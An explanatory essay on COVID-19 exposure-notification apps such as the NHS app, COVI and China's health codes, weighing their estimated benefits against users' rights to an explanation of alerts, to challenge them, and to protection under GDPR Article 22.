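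Parker and colleagues go further and argue that an app can increase people's autonomy. In spring 2020 a third of the world's population was under some form of lockdown, which restricted people whether or not they posed any risk. If an app could ask only those who had probably been exposed to isolate, everyone else could go out again. They think governments should introduce such an app wherever feasible, as part of a wider package, and that it would help individuals "to make informed choices" about protecting others. Their case depends on reliable tests, practical support for people who isolate, and protection for their jobs.

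Comparing an automatic alert with a lockdown is fair for the first months of the pandemic, when staff could not have traced everyone. The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether a person should review the alert or whether the message should give the score, because all of these options would be less restrictive than a lockdown.

Sam's freedom also depends on having information to judge with. If he does not know the day of the contact, he cannot tell whether it happened on the train or in his sister's kitchen, and he cannot use what he knows about the open window. Masel and colleagues likewise object that users could not combine what they knew about masks and ventilation with what the phone had recorded. Parker and colleagues themselves list a transparent, auditable and "easily explained" algorithm among the likely requirements for public trust, but explaining the algorithm would tell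 Sam how scores work in general and leave him to guess about his own. It is also unclear how free he was, given what employers expected of him and how the message was worded.

### What the NHS app prevented

These arguments matter only if the alerts did some good. The 2020 modelling paper calculates how much tracing an app can achieve by squaring the share of people who use it, because both people in a contact need it, then multiplying by the chance that it detects an infectious contact and by the reduction in infectiousness that follows the alert. Kendall and colleagues report that at the peak, in June 2021, 29% of people aged 16 or over in England and Wales had contact tracing switched on. The app could therefore have covered about 8% of contacts between people of that age (0.29 squared), or more if users tended to mix with one another.

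Masel and colleagues divide the process into six steps, from both people having the app to the second person changing their behaviour. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, transmission falls by 26%, but if each succeeds 40% of the time, it falls by 0.4%. They conclude that most apps did not live up to their promise, though they rate the NHS app among the best that used the Google/Apple system. *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control*, a modelling study that used detailed records of real contacts, finds that apps can control new outbreaks only when combined with masks, distancing, quick isolation and high compliance. Stricter settings contained the virus better but sent large numbers of people into quarantine unnecessarily.

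For the NHS app, Kendall and colleagues estimate that alerts prevented about 1 million cases in the first year, with 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths. They multiplied five quantities for each day:

cases averted = alerts × share of those alerted who were infected × share of their infectious period left × reduction in their risky contacts × size of the chain of infections each would have started

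The share of the infectious period counts only the time before the person would have found out another way, for example from a friend or from symptoms. Suppose that 1,000 alerts reach 60 infected people, close to the 5% to 7% of recipients who tested positive after an alert in late 2020. If half of their infectious period is left and they cut their risky contacts by 60%, the effect is 60 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18, equivalent to preventing all further spread from 18 people. If each of the 18 would have started a chain of eight cases, the 1,000 alerts avert 144 cases. The published totals give about 143 per 1,000 alerts.

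The 60% is an assumption about how people behaved. Kendall and colleagues used it up to 17 May 2021, with a plausible range of 38% to 82%, then lowered it to 40%, with a range of 20% to 60%, because opinion and policy had changed. The low and high values give estimates of 450,000 to 1.4 million cases, 20,000 to 60,000 hospital cases and 4,600 to 13,000 deaths averted. If nobody had changed their behaviour after an alert, all three estimates would be zero. Data on what people did are limited. Masel and colleagues cite an estimate that only 11% of people in the UK quarantined on every recommended day, though the figure was much higher among app users.

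One piece of evidence depends less on such assumptions. On 29 October 2020 an update changed the app's settings, and the number of alerts per index case rose 2.9 times. An earlier study, which Kendall and colleagues summarise, found that the estimated preventive effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, as one would expect if the alerts were preventing infections. The first-year estimate may also be too low, since it leaves out people who met fewer friends to avoid an alert. Four of its authors had signed the 2020 paper that proposed the idea, but they set out their assumptions in enough detail for others to vary them.

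On the central estimate, the alerts averted about one death for every 730 sent, and about one hospital case for every 160. Many people would accept ten days at home at those rates, even if they knew they were probably not infected.

The study compares the app with no app, not automatic alerts with alerts that a person had checked. The harm done by delay and the queues at the peaks make it likely that prior review would have lost a good part of the benefit, but nobody measured how much. The estimate also does not measure the effect of hiding the score. A message that gave Sam the same advice along with his score would have arrived just as quickly, and whether it would have prevented more infections or fewer depends on how people react to seeing their risk.

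### COVI and the hidden risk level

Unlike the NHS app, COVI was designed to estimate how likely its user was to be infected, and how contagious they had been on each of the past 14 days. Users would enter their age, sex, health conditions, symptoms and habits, such as wearing a mask. The phone would add a rough location, taken from its internet address, and its Bluetooth record of contacts. A machine-learning model on the phone would then make the estimates from this data.

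Suppose Ruth develops a sore throat on Wednesday, a day before her test. Under the NHS app, nothing would happen yet. With COVI, she enters the symptom, and her phone raises its estimate of how contagious she was on Monday, converts it to one of 16 levels and sends the new level to Sam's phone. Sam's phone recalculates his risk from this and the other data it holds about him. If his level changes enough, his phone sends updates to the people he has met since, so a warning can pass along a chain of people before any of them has tested positive. A tracer approving warnings in advance would have to approve every link in that chain. Bengio and colleagues chose to have no human in the loop at this point because Canada's public health services were already overwhelmed.

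Sam would see advice in place of a number. In the team's simulations there were four grades of it:

- wash your hands
- wear a mask and keep 2 metres from others
- cut the length of your contacts by half and avoid places you have not been before
- quarantine and get a test if one is available

Matching the message to the level of risk is better than sending the same message for scores of 1.12 and 20. Someone at slightly raised risk gets a modest request, although in the simulations ten of the 16 levels led to quarantine.

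Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons for hiding the risk level. The first is that people respond to a specific number in different ways, some of them counterproductive. One person might panic at 10%, while another might take it as permission to go to a party. The second reason is stigma. If the app displayed a risk level, a shopkeeper or employer could demand to see it at the door, and an employee might have no real choice but to show it. The team avoided the obvious colour schemes of some other apps for the same reason.

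The argument from stigma is the better of the two, because it is about protecting the user from other people. But graded advice still reveals something about the score, since an employer who sees a recommendation to quarantine can infer that the score was high. The argument also applies only to the main screen, and an app could keep the details somewhere less exposed for users who wanted them. The argument from counterproductive reactions depends on evidence about how users behave, and it supports withholding the score even from a user who asks for it privately.

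COVI was much more open about data. Its layered privacy notice began with a mostly graphical page, which led to a fuller text, then to a list of common questions on the website, and finally to the complete privacy policy, so that users could stop when they had learned enough. The team planned to give a short quiz to a random sample of users and rewrite whatever those users had misunderstood. Sam would have been able to learn from all this what information the app collected and where it went, but not why his advice was stricter on Thursday than on Wednesday.

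According to the white paper, COVI could not fully replace manual tracing, "especially in difficult cases where professional judgment is needed". The designers also concede that fully automatic systems may be easier to attack because no person checks each step. They hoped that machine learning would make up for some of the missing human intuition. They list masks and physical barriers among the factors that affect transmission risk, so COVI might have dealt with some cases like the cashier's. Users rated as high risk might also be advised to contact the local health service for a test and then, with consent, manual tracing. But difficult cases are not always high-risk, and someone with a mistakenly low estimate would have had little reason to seek a person out.

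### Objections to COVI

In a critical response to the white paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), a non-profit research body, pointed out that the team had trained the model on synthetic data (simulated histories of imaginary people) and asked how well these represented Canada's different communities. Early users might trust advice based on little real data, and a falsely low estimate could give someone the confidence to take risks.

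The evidence for the model's benefits was also synthetic. Bengio and colleagues simulated a population of 1,000 in which 60% used the app. For the same overall amount of contact between people, the virus spread more slowly with the machine-learning app than with ordinary digital tracing or uniform distancing. The simulated users behaved as programmed. The institute objected that the team did not appear to have tested how its recommendations affected real people's behaviour, although the whole scheme depended on it. This objection is especially strong for the hidden risk level, which was hidden because of a prediction about how people would behave.

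The institute also criticised the team for not releasing the code or the training data, which outsiders would need to check its claims. The white paper did promise to publish the code under an open licence. Releasing this material matters more when an app withholds the score from its users, because only outside experts could then notice that the scores are wrong.

The white paper proposed that an independent non-profit organisation run COVI and take responsibility for its operation. The institute asked whether this organisation would be separate from the developers, and who would be accountable to users if the app failed and harmed them. It could be the government, if it had endorsed the app, or Mila, where the developers worked. The institute found no body or individual in the proposal that an injured user could hold to account.

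To make it harder for Sam to guess that Ruth was the source, COVI would delay each message by a random period of up to a day. The institute said this delay put other people at risk. The designers could reply that they had time to spare because their warnings started earlier, at the first symptom. But if an app can delay a warning by up to a day to protect Ruth's privacy, it is hard to argue that warnings are always too urgent to wait a few hours for someone to check a doubtful case.

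None of these disputes was settled in practice. In an addendum dated 14 July 2020, Bengio and colleagues reported that the Canadian government had declined to endorse COVI and would promote a different decentralised app. They decided not to launch a rival app, and planned to release their code and models to researchers and any other government that wanted to build on them.

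## The case for automatic alerts that can be explained and questioned

Someone can accept that phones should send alerts without waiting for approval and still think Sam should be able to find out why he got one and reach a person who can withdraw it. The need for speed explains why nobody reviewed his case on Thursday, but it doesn't rule out a review on Friday, because correcting his alert doesn't delay anyone else's.

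Two officials at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, took this position early on, in their *Joint Statement on Digital Contact Tracing* of 28 April 2020. Alessandra Pierucci chaired the committee for Convention 108, the Council's data protection treaty, and Jean-Philippe Walter was the Council's Data Protection Commissioner. They wrote that people should face no consequences from a contact-tracing system without a clear way to challenge them. They also wrote that people should have a right to know the reasoning behind the processing of their data when an authority applies the results to them.

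The European Data Protection Board had wanted no one to receive advice based on automated processing alone. Pierucci and Walter would allow an automated alert to come first, on certain conditions. A leaflet on how the NHS scores contacts would not meet those conditions, because Sam has a right to know the reasoning in his own case, for example that the app recorded a ten-minute contact at 1.5 metres on Monday.

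In the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Contact tracing applications* (2022), the rapporteur, British politician Duncan Baker, pointed out that false alarms can cause needless isolation and make users distrust later warnings. A health authority therefore has its own reasons for wanting to hear about mistakes.

### What an app should explain

The World Health Organization published its interim guidance, *Ethical considerations to guide the use of digital proximity tracking technologies* (2020), a month after the joint statement. It said governments should give people meaningful information about how an app predicts risk, including the data behind any model, how useful the model is and what kinds of error it makes. It also said alerts should explain clearly what users can do and what follows from each choice, and that nobody should face a penalty, or lose health care or financial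 benefits, for ignoring an alert.

The WHO was less exact about challenges. It wanted people to be able to learn about and challenge measures for collecting, combining, storing and using their data, and to have effective remedies for unjustified surveillance. That protects Sam if an official misuses his contact record. Whether he could also challenge a wrong result from proper use of the record depends on how broadly one reads the part about use.

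Parker and colleagues include an easily explained algorithm among their conditions for public trust. They also suggest an oversight body that includes members of the public, and ethical principles that the authority publishes at the outset. These proposals all apply to the system as a whole.

Shukla, Rajan and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Guidelines for Contact Tracing Applications*, came closer to Sam's question. They recommended that governments publish all the code and let trusted outsiders check that the program on people's phones matches it. They also recommended that the app explain which factors contributed to each risk score, and by how much. They wanted the score kept private too, which is consistent with explaining it if they meant private from other people.

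The request for amounts is hard to meet with the NHS formula because the score is a product, not a sum. The app can't divide Sam's 1.19 into points for his ten minutes and points for his 1.5 metres. It could instead tell him how much each factor would have had to change for him to avoid an alert. At 1.5 metres, he would have avoided one by leaving before about 9.4 minutes. Over ten minutes, he would have avoided one by sitting more than about 1.55 metres away. These counterfactual explanations need no mathematics from the reader, and they show Sam how close his case was to the threshold.

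### Why explanation and challenge belong together

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them for informed self-advocacy, and the burden of providing them is tolerable. By informed self-advocacy she means the ability to put one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt one's conduct to their rules. She argues that this ability matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot choose to leave, and that opaque decisions threaten it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI introduced an interview with her by noting that people who get little or no reason for a decision have no basis to object.

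She asks for explanations based on rules, both causal and normative. For Sam, a causal explanation would be that Monday's encounter took his score above the threshold of 1.11, and he could reply that there was a screen between him and the other person. A normative explanation would give the health authority's reasons for setting the threshold there and asking people above it to stay at home, and he could argue that the threshold is too low.

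Her argument only partly fits exposure alerts, because Sam can delete the app but could not opt out of, say, the tax office. But the NHS ran the only official app in England and Wales, so he could not ask a rival service for a second opinion on the same contact.

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm make a related argument about medicine in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020). They hold that patients should be able to contest an AI system's diagnosis, and therefore need to know how the system used data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between it and the health professionals. An explanation is thus enough if it lets the person object. Sam could object without seeing the source code, but he would need to know the facts of Monday's encounter, that signal strength varies with where people carry their phones, what share of alerted people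 turn out to be infected, and that no person had checked his case.

An explanation is of little use, however, if nobody has to consider objections to it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner and Kleemann, 2025) summarises four models of a right to contest developed by Kaminski and Urban. Lawmakers can spell out the procedure in advance, including notice and deadlines for complaints and answers, or declare a right to contest and leave the details to others. In either case, they can tie challenges to specific grounds or guarantee only a process.

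Pierucci and Walter's clear facility leaves the details to others. That might do for a refused loan, where the applicant can wait while the bank works out its complaints procedure. But Sam's isolation lasted only two weeks, and he could have spent most of it waiting for somebody to decide who should answer him. A detailed rule that states the grounds for a challenge suits exposure alerts better. These could include a wall or screen between the two phones, or a phone left in a locker.

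Hirsbrunner and Kleemann also describe a procedure that Lyons and colleagues set out in 2021. The system decides, notifies the person, tells them they can contest the decision, explains it, and lets them object, which starts a review. The NHS app completed the first steps, and its users could ring an advice line, but Sam had little to tell the operator without an explanation.

They further argue that the burden of proof should fall on the operator of the system, not on the person who objects. This is awkward for the Google/Apple system because the health authority has no record of Sam's encounter. It could never prove that an alert was correct, so every objection would succeed. If the burden fell on Sam, he would have to prove that there had been a wall between him and a stranger several days earlier. One solution would be to let him choose to show the reviewer the record on his own phone.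 The reviewer could then check his account against it, and the authority would still hold no record of people who had not objected.

### Philosophers who reject a general right

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She would judge the systems by their outcomes instead. Her objection is serious for COVI's machine-learning model but much weaker for the NHS app, which uses a fixed formula.

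In *No right to an explanation* (2025), which MINT Research summarises, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Many people who get an alert probably want only to know what to do next, and an app could put the reasons behind a button for those who want them. But the point about targeting is a good one, because designers can easily produce an explanation that is no use to Sam.

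### What people ask for when they want to object

Much of this literature works out in theory what people need, but Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked people directly in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*. In the summer of 2023 they interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Seven knew little about AI, seven a moderate amount and seven a lot.

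Each participant read a fictional letter from their own city, warning that they had let their home illegally and could face a penalty of up to 21,750 euros. They could object by telephone within six weeks. They then read an information sheet about the AI system that had helped to pick out their case. The researchers based this system on a real one that Amsterdam had designed to rank reports of illegal letting but had not put into use by January 2024.

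All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. The sheet explained this with a list of factors and a number beside each, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. This is very close to what Shukla and colleagues recommended for contact-tracing apps, but it did not help. One participant asked for a concrete reason and added, "Don't give me these numbers." The weights did not show people what they had done wrong or how to put it right.

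Exposure alerts have an advantage here because Sam can compare the date, duration and distance of a contact with his memory. He can dispute "about ten minutes, about 1.5 metres, on Monday" far more easily than a score of 1.19.

Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they did not see how they could use the information. Those with experience in AI fairness did want to question the model and its development. This suggests that explaining the alert mainly helps the people who receive it, while explaining the system mainly helps experts acting for them.

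People generally preferred a human reviewer to an automated one, because they thought a person could deal with unclear cases and change the result. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They thought it more realistic to challenge the system itself as a group than alone, and some thought a group could spot patterns among wrongly flagged cases. Recipients of exposure alerts were anonymous, so cashiers who kept getting alerts while working behind screens had no easy way to find one another, and somebody would have to collect their complaints.

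Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that all participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and that the results may not transfer beyond systems that enforce public policy. A few participants would not have read the information sheet outside the interview. The letter also accused people of breaking the law, which an exposure alert does not do. Someone who fears infection may care less about proof and more about getting a test.

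### After the wages are lost

The same interviews support an objection from people who want alerts reviewed before they are sent. Participants thought it unfair that someone wrongly flagged should have to correct the system's mistake, and a few wanted compensation for their time. One wanted the city's employees to contest the AI's result "before they send you the letter". A wrongly flagged cashier on hourly pay can lose her first day's wages before anyone answers her call, and a later review can't undo a night spent worrying that she has infected her mother.

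The harm that later review prevents depends largely on how many people use it. Suppose 100 people with false alerts each face ten days of isolation, or 1,000 days in total. If half of them object and a reviewer releases them after two days, the total falls to 600. Cutting the wait to one day would reduce it by only another 50 days, whereas keeping the two-day wait and persuading three quarters of them to object would reduce it by another 200. Giving reasons for alerts also matters here, since people who cannot tell that their alert was false are unlikely to question it.

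Reviewing alerts only when recipients object takes far fewer staff than reviewing every alert before it is sent. If one recipient in twenty had objected to the NHS app's roughly 7 million alerts in its first year, and each review had taken ten minutes, the work would have needed about 30 full-time staff. A week with four times the usual number of objections would have needed 120. Objections would not arrive at a steady rate, because a faulty update could send out thousands of false alerts at once. Yurrita and colleagues warn that harm can multiply when a system malfunctions at scale, and that the staff saved on first decisions may not match the staff needed for disputes.

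Prior review would still be better for the cashier if it were quick and accurate. Paying everyone who isolates would cover her lost wages without anyone having to decide which alerts were false, but it would not relieve her worry.

### Arguing one's way out of isolation

People who would withhold the reasons for an alert fear that disclosing them will do harm. If Sam learns the date of a contact, for example, he may work out that Ruth was the index case. The WHO thought that apps did not need to collect the time of a contact, though the date might be useful.

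They also fear that users will argue their way out of isolation, for instance by falsely claiming there was a screen. But an alert from the NHS app created no legal duty to isolate, so anyone determined to go out could ignore it. Users have a reason to lie to a reviewer only if getting the alert withdrawn brings some benefit, such as permission to return to a workplace that sends alerted staff home.

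Honest people may be the bigger problem, because an explanation can lead them to dismiss an alert. Sam learns that he was about 7% over the threshold and concludes that he is practically safe, although the threshold does not separate safe contacts from dangerous ones. But someone who had assumed that the phone picked up a neighbour through the wall may take the alert seriously on learning that it came from half an hour at close range on the day of a meeting. Which reaction is more common may depend on how the app words the explanation.

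Limiting reviews to facts that the score leaves out would remove part of the difficulty. Sam could tell a reviewer about a screen, but could not dispute whether 1.19 should count. Complaints about the threshold would go to whoever audits the system, because changing it would affect everybody.

### What the view requires

A system would have to meet four requirements:

- A public method. The health authority publishes the formula, the threshold and its reasons for choosing that threshold, and updates the account whenever it changes any of them. It also publishes the code, so that outsiders can check what the phones are running.
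- Reasons for the alert. The user can see the date, the approximate duration and the closeness of the contact, as far as the index case's privacy allows, along with a plain statement of how uncertain those estimates are.
- A reachable reviewer with power to change the outcome. The alert comes with a way to object, the accepted grounds and a time limit for the answer. The reviewer can look at the encounter record if the user shares it, and can withdraw the alert.
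- An independent audit. A body separate from the developers and the health authority compares scores with actual infections, looks for patterns in the objections and publishes what it finds. The WHO wanted independent overseers to have access to all the information they needed, and to stay in place after the pandemic until the authorities had completely dismantled the technology.

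## Whether an alert is advice or a decision

The case for explaining alerts and letting people question them assumes that an alert decides something. A defender of automatic alerts can argue that the app only advised Sam to stay at home, so there was no decision for a reviewer to overturn. European data protection law has a test for whether an alert counts as a decision. If it does, the health authority needed a legal ground for making that decision without human involvement, and Sam had a right to challenge it. The UK's health departments ran nearly identical apps but disagreed about whether their alerts met the test.

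### What Article 22 covers

The test is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

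In Sam's case the processing was plainly automated, since nobody looked at his ten minutes on the train. A human check would have made a difference only if it was timely, competent and more than a token gesture, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal guide from London's office for technology in local government. LOTI also points out that the legal effect of a review depends on when it happens. If someone had examined Sam's case before the alert, with the power to stop it, the alert would have fallen outside Article 22. The decision would still count as automated if the review came afterwards, but the review would provide one of the safeguards the article demands.

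A legal effect changes a person's rights or duties. A "similarly significant" effect is vaguer. In guidance finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities consider how far a decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination.

Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. A decision may use health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and again there must be safeguards. An exposure alert starts from somebody's positive test, so this stricter rule probably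 applies.

If the alert fails any part of the test, none of Article 22 applies. Sam would keep his general data protection rights, such as access to his data, but he could not use the article to make a person reconsider the alert.

### Four readings of much the same alert

The first official view on whether an alert is a decision came from NHSX, the NHS's digital unit, which trialled the original, centralised app on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. Its impact assessment classed the app's alerts as solely automated decisions with significant effects. Michael Veale, a law scholar at University College London, agreed in his *Analysis of the NHSX Contact Tracing App 'Isle of Wight' Data Protection Impact Assessment*, but found that NHSX had no valid lawful basis for making such decisions. He added that NHSX had to give users information about the logic behind them.

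Harris (2020) explains in *Will the government's contact tracing app be legal?* that NHSX relied on 2002 regulations about the control of patient information. Veale argues that these regulations authorise people to collect, use and share data, but do not authorise a machine to make decisions based on it. Harris adds that even if they did, the GDPR also requires the authorising law to protect people's rights, and these regulations contained no suitable safeguards.

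By October 2021, when the app for England and Wales had run on the Google/Apple system for a year, the official position had softened. NHS Test and Trace considered it "arguable" whether Article 22 applied, and undertook to comply "as if it were engaged". It told new users that contact tracing included a type of automated decision-making and referred them to NHS 111. It also relied on section 2A of the NHS Act 2006 instead of the 2002 regulations. Section 2A lets the Secretary of State take whatever steps he considers appropriate to protect public health.

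That power is broad enough to cover decisions as well as data, so it meets Veale's objection better. Harris's point about safeguards is harder to meet, because such a general power makes no provision for people who want to dispute an alert. Section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 partly filled this gap by letting people ask the authority to reconsider an automated decision that a law had authorised. But the authority normally had a month to respond, and Sam's isolation would have been over by then.

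Treating alerts as decisions also made it awkward to offer the app to 16- and 17-year-olds, since under the GDPR's preamble solely automated decisions should not concern children. NHS Test and Trace replied that this was not a prohibition, and that advice to isolate should apply to young users as it did to adults.

Northern Ireland's app used the same Google/Apple system, but the Northern Ireland Department of Health's assessment of July 2020 plainly describes the match between two phones as a decision "that a close contact has taken place". The department accepted that this decision was solely automated and significantly affected users, and justified it by the explicit consent they gave when they set up the app. Yet the department also described users as making an informed decision about whether to isolate.

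In *The Protect Scotland App Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2021), the Scottish Government describes the alert as an automated process that involves no human and relies on the user's consent, but emphasises that the choice to isolate "is ultimately the App User's".

| App | Solely automated decision with significant effects? | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Isle of Wight trial, May 2020 | yes | 2002 regulations on patient information |
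| Northern Ireland, July 2020 | yes | explicit consent |
| Scotland, March 2021 | automated, but the user decides whether to isolate | consent |
| England and Wales, October 2021 | arguable; complies as if it were | NHS Act 2006 and substantial public interest |

The last three apps did the same job with the same phone software, so the technology cannot explain the differences. Northern Ireland looked at the step where the phone calculates that Sam was exposed, and Scotland looked at the step where Sam decides what to do about it. Northern Ireland's description seems more accurate, because the phone made that calculation without Sam's involvement or knowledge, and he could only choose whether to act on the result.

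England promised app users the safeguards of Article 22 without settling whether it applied to them, which was sensible in an emergency. But the promise was weaker than a legal right. If Sam had complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that NHS 111 could not properly review his case, the department could still have replied that Article 22 did not cover him.

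### How free was Sam to ignore it?

From 28 September 2020, people in England had a legal duty to isolate if a contact tracer told them to, with fines from £1,000 up to £10,000 for repeated breaches. The regulations expressly excluded notifications from the app. Suppose Ruth had lunch with a colleague on the day she sat near Sam, and gives the colleague's name to a tracer. The colleague must stay at home or risk a fine, while Sam, who may have been just as close to Ruth for just as long, can legally go to the shops.

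Legislators could hardly have made alerts binding, since nobody can enforce a duty against people whom the health service cannot identify. There was also an objection on principle. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Contact tracing* (2020) summarises a panel in May 2020 at which the technology law professor Lilian Edwards pointed to a loophole in the emergency legislation. Anyone who broke an official direction could face a fine, and it was unclear whether an alert might lead to one. She thought it would always be disproportionate to punish somebody over another person's self-reported symptoms. The later app used test results instead, which removes part of her objection, but the distance and duration of contact were still estimates.

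The alert's effect on money is less clear. The government paid £500 to people on low incomes who lost earnings because they had to isolate. At first only people whom the tracing service had contacted could claim, but from December 2020 people with only an app alert could too. In Scotland, the app could produce a self-isolation certificate, which users could send to an employer, or to the local council to support a grant application. The Scottish Government notes that councils administered these grants under welfare legislation.

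The 2018 European guidance treats the award or denial of a statutory social benefit as a legal effect. Although the council made the award, a worker whose phone had recorded slightly too short a contact would have had no certificate from the app to send. Of the three assessments of Google/Apple apps, Scotland's relies most on the user's freedom to decide, but Scotland's app produced the document that other people were most likely to act on.

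Under English law, it was an offence for an employer to knowingly let someone with a legal duty to isolate come in to work. No such rule covered app alerts, so Sam's employer could send him home or expect him at his desk, and Sam could not cite a legal duty to stay at home. In July 2021 the government gave inconsistent messages. Paul Scully, a business minister, described the alerts as advisory and said the choice was up to workers and employers. Downing Street then insisted that it was crucial for people to isolate when the app told them to, and that businesses should support them.

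Estimates of the app's effect count against the claim that it only advised people. Kendall and colleagues' estimate that the app prevented about a million cases depends on people sharply reducing their risky contacts after an alert. An authority that uses this estimate to justify its app cannot easily maintain that alerts had no significant effect on the people who received them.

The alert reached Sam because of a record of whom he had been near, whereas an anti-smoking poster addresses everyone who walks past. This difference weakens one defence of the advice view, that anti-smoking campaigns also change behaviour and nobody calls a poster a decision. The better defence is that many people ignored the advice or followed it only in part. The consequences also varied, since ten days at home cost a cashier her wages but may have cost an office worker with a laptop very little. However, the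 health authority could not tell which of them it was addressing, which is a reason to treat every alert as potentially significant.

### Does it matter that the app was voluntary?

Sam chose to install the app and could have deleted it, but its alerts could still be decisions. People also choose to apply for credit online, and the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of such an application as an example of a decision. The Northern Ireland Department of Health argued that people faced no consequence for not using the app, because officials could not tell who had it. This is a good reason to think that the app was a modest intrusion, but it does not show that an alert was only advice.

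Voluntary use matters more as a legal ground, because Northern Ireland's reliance on consent works only if people were free to refuse, and a private employer or landlord could take that freedom away. Harris reports that an Australian employer tried to make its workers use the country's app until a government order stopped it. The UK had no equivalent protection, and the barrister Simon Murray told the panel in May 2020 that he did not think even the Equality Act would help someone who suffered discrimination for not using the app. Harris concludes that consent no longer clearly justifies an app's automated decisions if employers or service providers coerce people into using it.

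Even without pressure, Sam's consent was weak permission. He gave it when he set up the app, perhaps months before the train journey, and could not foresee the result. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines of April 2020 advised that an app could be voluntary without relying on consent as its legal ground, and that a task in the public interest was a more suitable ground. England's approach is closer to that. It leaves Sam with less control, because the authority comes from an Act of Parliament rather than from consent he could withdraw, but it does not depend on the idea that he agreed to each alert in advance.

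### When a colour decides

China's health codes were clearly decisions rather than advice. The first appeared in Hangzhou in February 2020, inside the payment app Alipay, and other cities and provinces soon adopted their own. Each user's phone displayed a coloured code. In the early Hangzhou version, green allowed someone to move around freely, yellow meant up to a week at home, and red meant two weeks of quarantine. Guards and staff checked the codes at stations, housing compounds, offices and shops. *The New York Times* reported in March 2020 that neither the company nor officials had explained in detail how the system classified people.

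A person with a red code could not weigh it up as Sam could his alert, because the guard at the station would not let them through. The NHS app also put people into categories without telling them why, though it used much less data. The main difference was that the NHS app showed the result only to Sam, and nobody had built gates that depended on it. A government or a large employer could have changed that without altering the app's code.

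Several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals in spring 2022, and depositors began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. In June many found that their codes had turned red although they had no known exposure to the virus. After a public outcry, the city's disciplinary commission reported that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and announced punishments for five of those responsible.

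This example is a problem for people who want a human to judge each case, because officials chose who got the false red codes. Article 22 would cover an ordinary red code that a computer assigned by itself, but it might not cover these, because people were involved in assigning them. Other parts of the GDPR, such as the rules that data must be accurate and that authorities may not reuse it for unrelated purposes, would have been a better defence. So would the design of the Google/Apple system, which gave officials no way to single Sam out.

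### When a score counts as a decision

The health codes had their effect because other people acted on them, and the EU's Court of Justice has since dealt with a similar arrangement in commerce. SCHUFA, a German agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

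The Court disagreed in December 2023. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that people would otherwise be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not have to explain a loan refusal it had not made. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

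The Scottish certificate comes closest to these facts. With the user's agreement, the app's certificate went to an employer or council, which acted on it without being able to check the exposure behind it. If employers sent home everyone with a certificate, it would be hard to see why a credit score was a decision and the alert was not. The case of an English user who showed an alert to a manager is less similar, because the app sent the manager nothing. If Sam told nobody, no third party drew on the score. Sam may have drawn strongly on it, but he is the person whom Article 22 protects, and the Court had no reason to consider that situation.

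The ruling came more than seven months after the NHS app closed, and British courts may consider such judgments but need not follow them. It would matter most to an EU country that launched a new app.

A second judgment, from February 2025, concerns what people can find out once a decision falls under Article 22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be.

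For Sam, this would rule out an answer that gave only the formula in the NHS's public account. It would favour telling him that he would not have been alerted if he had left the train a minute earlier. Where an explanation would expose another person's data, the Court says the company should give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A health authority using the Google/Apple system would have no such information to hand over unless Sam supplied the record from his phone.

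### Would new laws reach the next app?

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists this change among those that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appears to have dropped from its compromise text.

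A later draft, which the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May, kept the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It also kept a clarification that a company may automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have taken it, but must choose the least intrusive of several equally effective methods. This clarification would hardly affect exposure alerts, because health authorities relied on consent or public health powers, not contracts. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that talks could start only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

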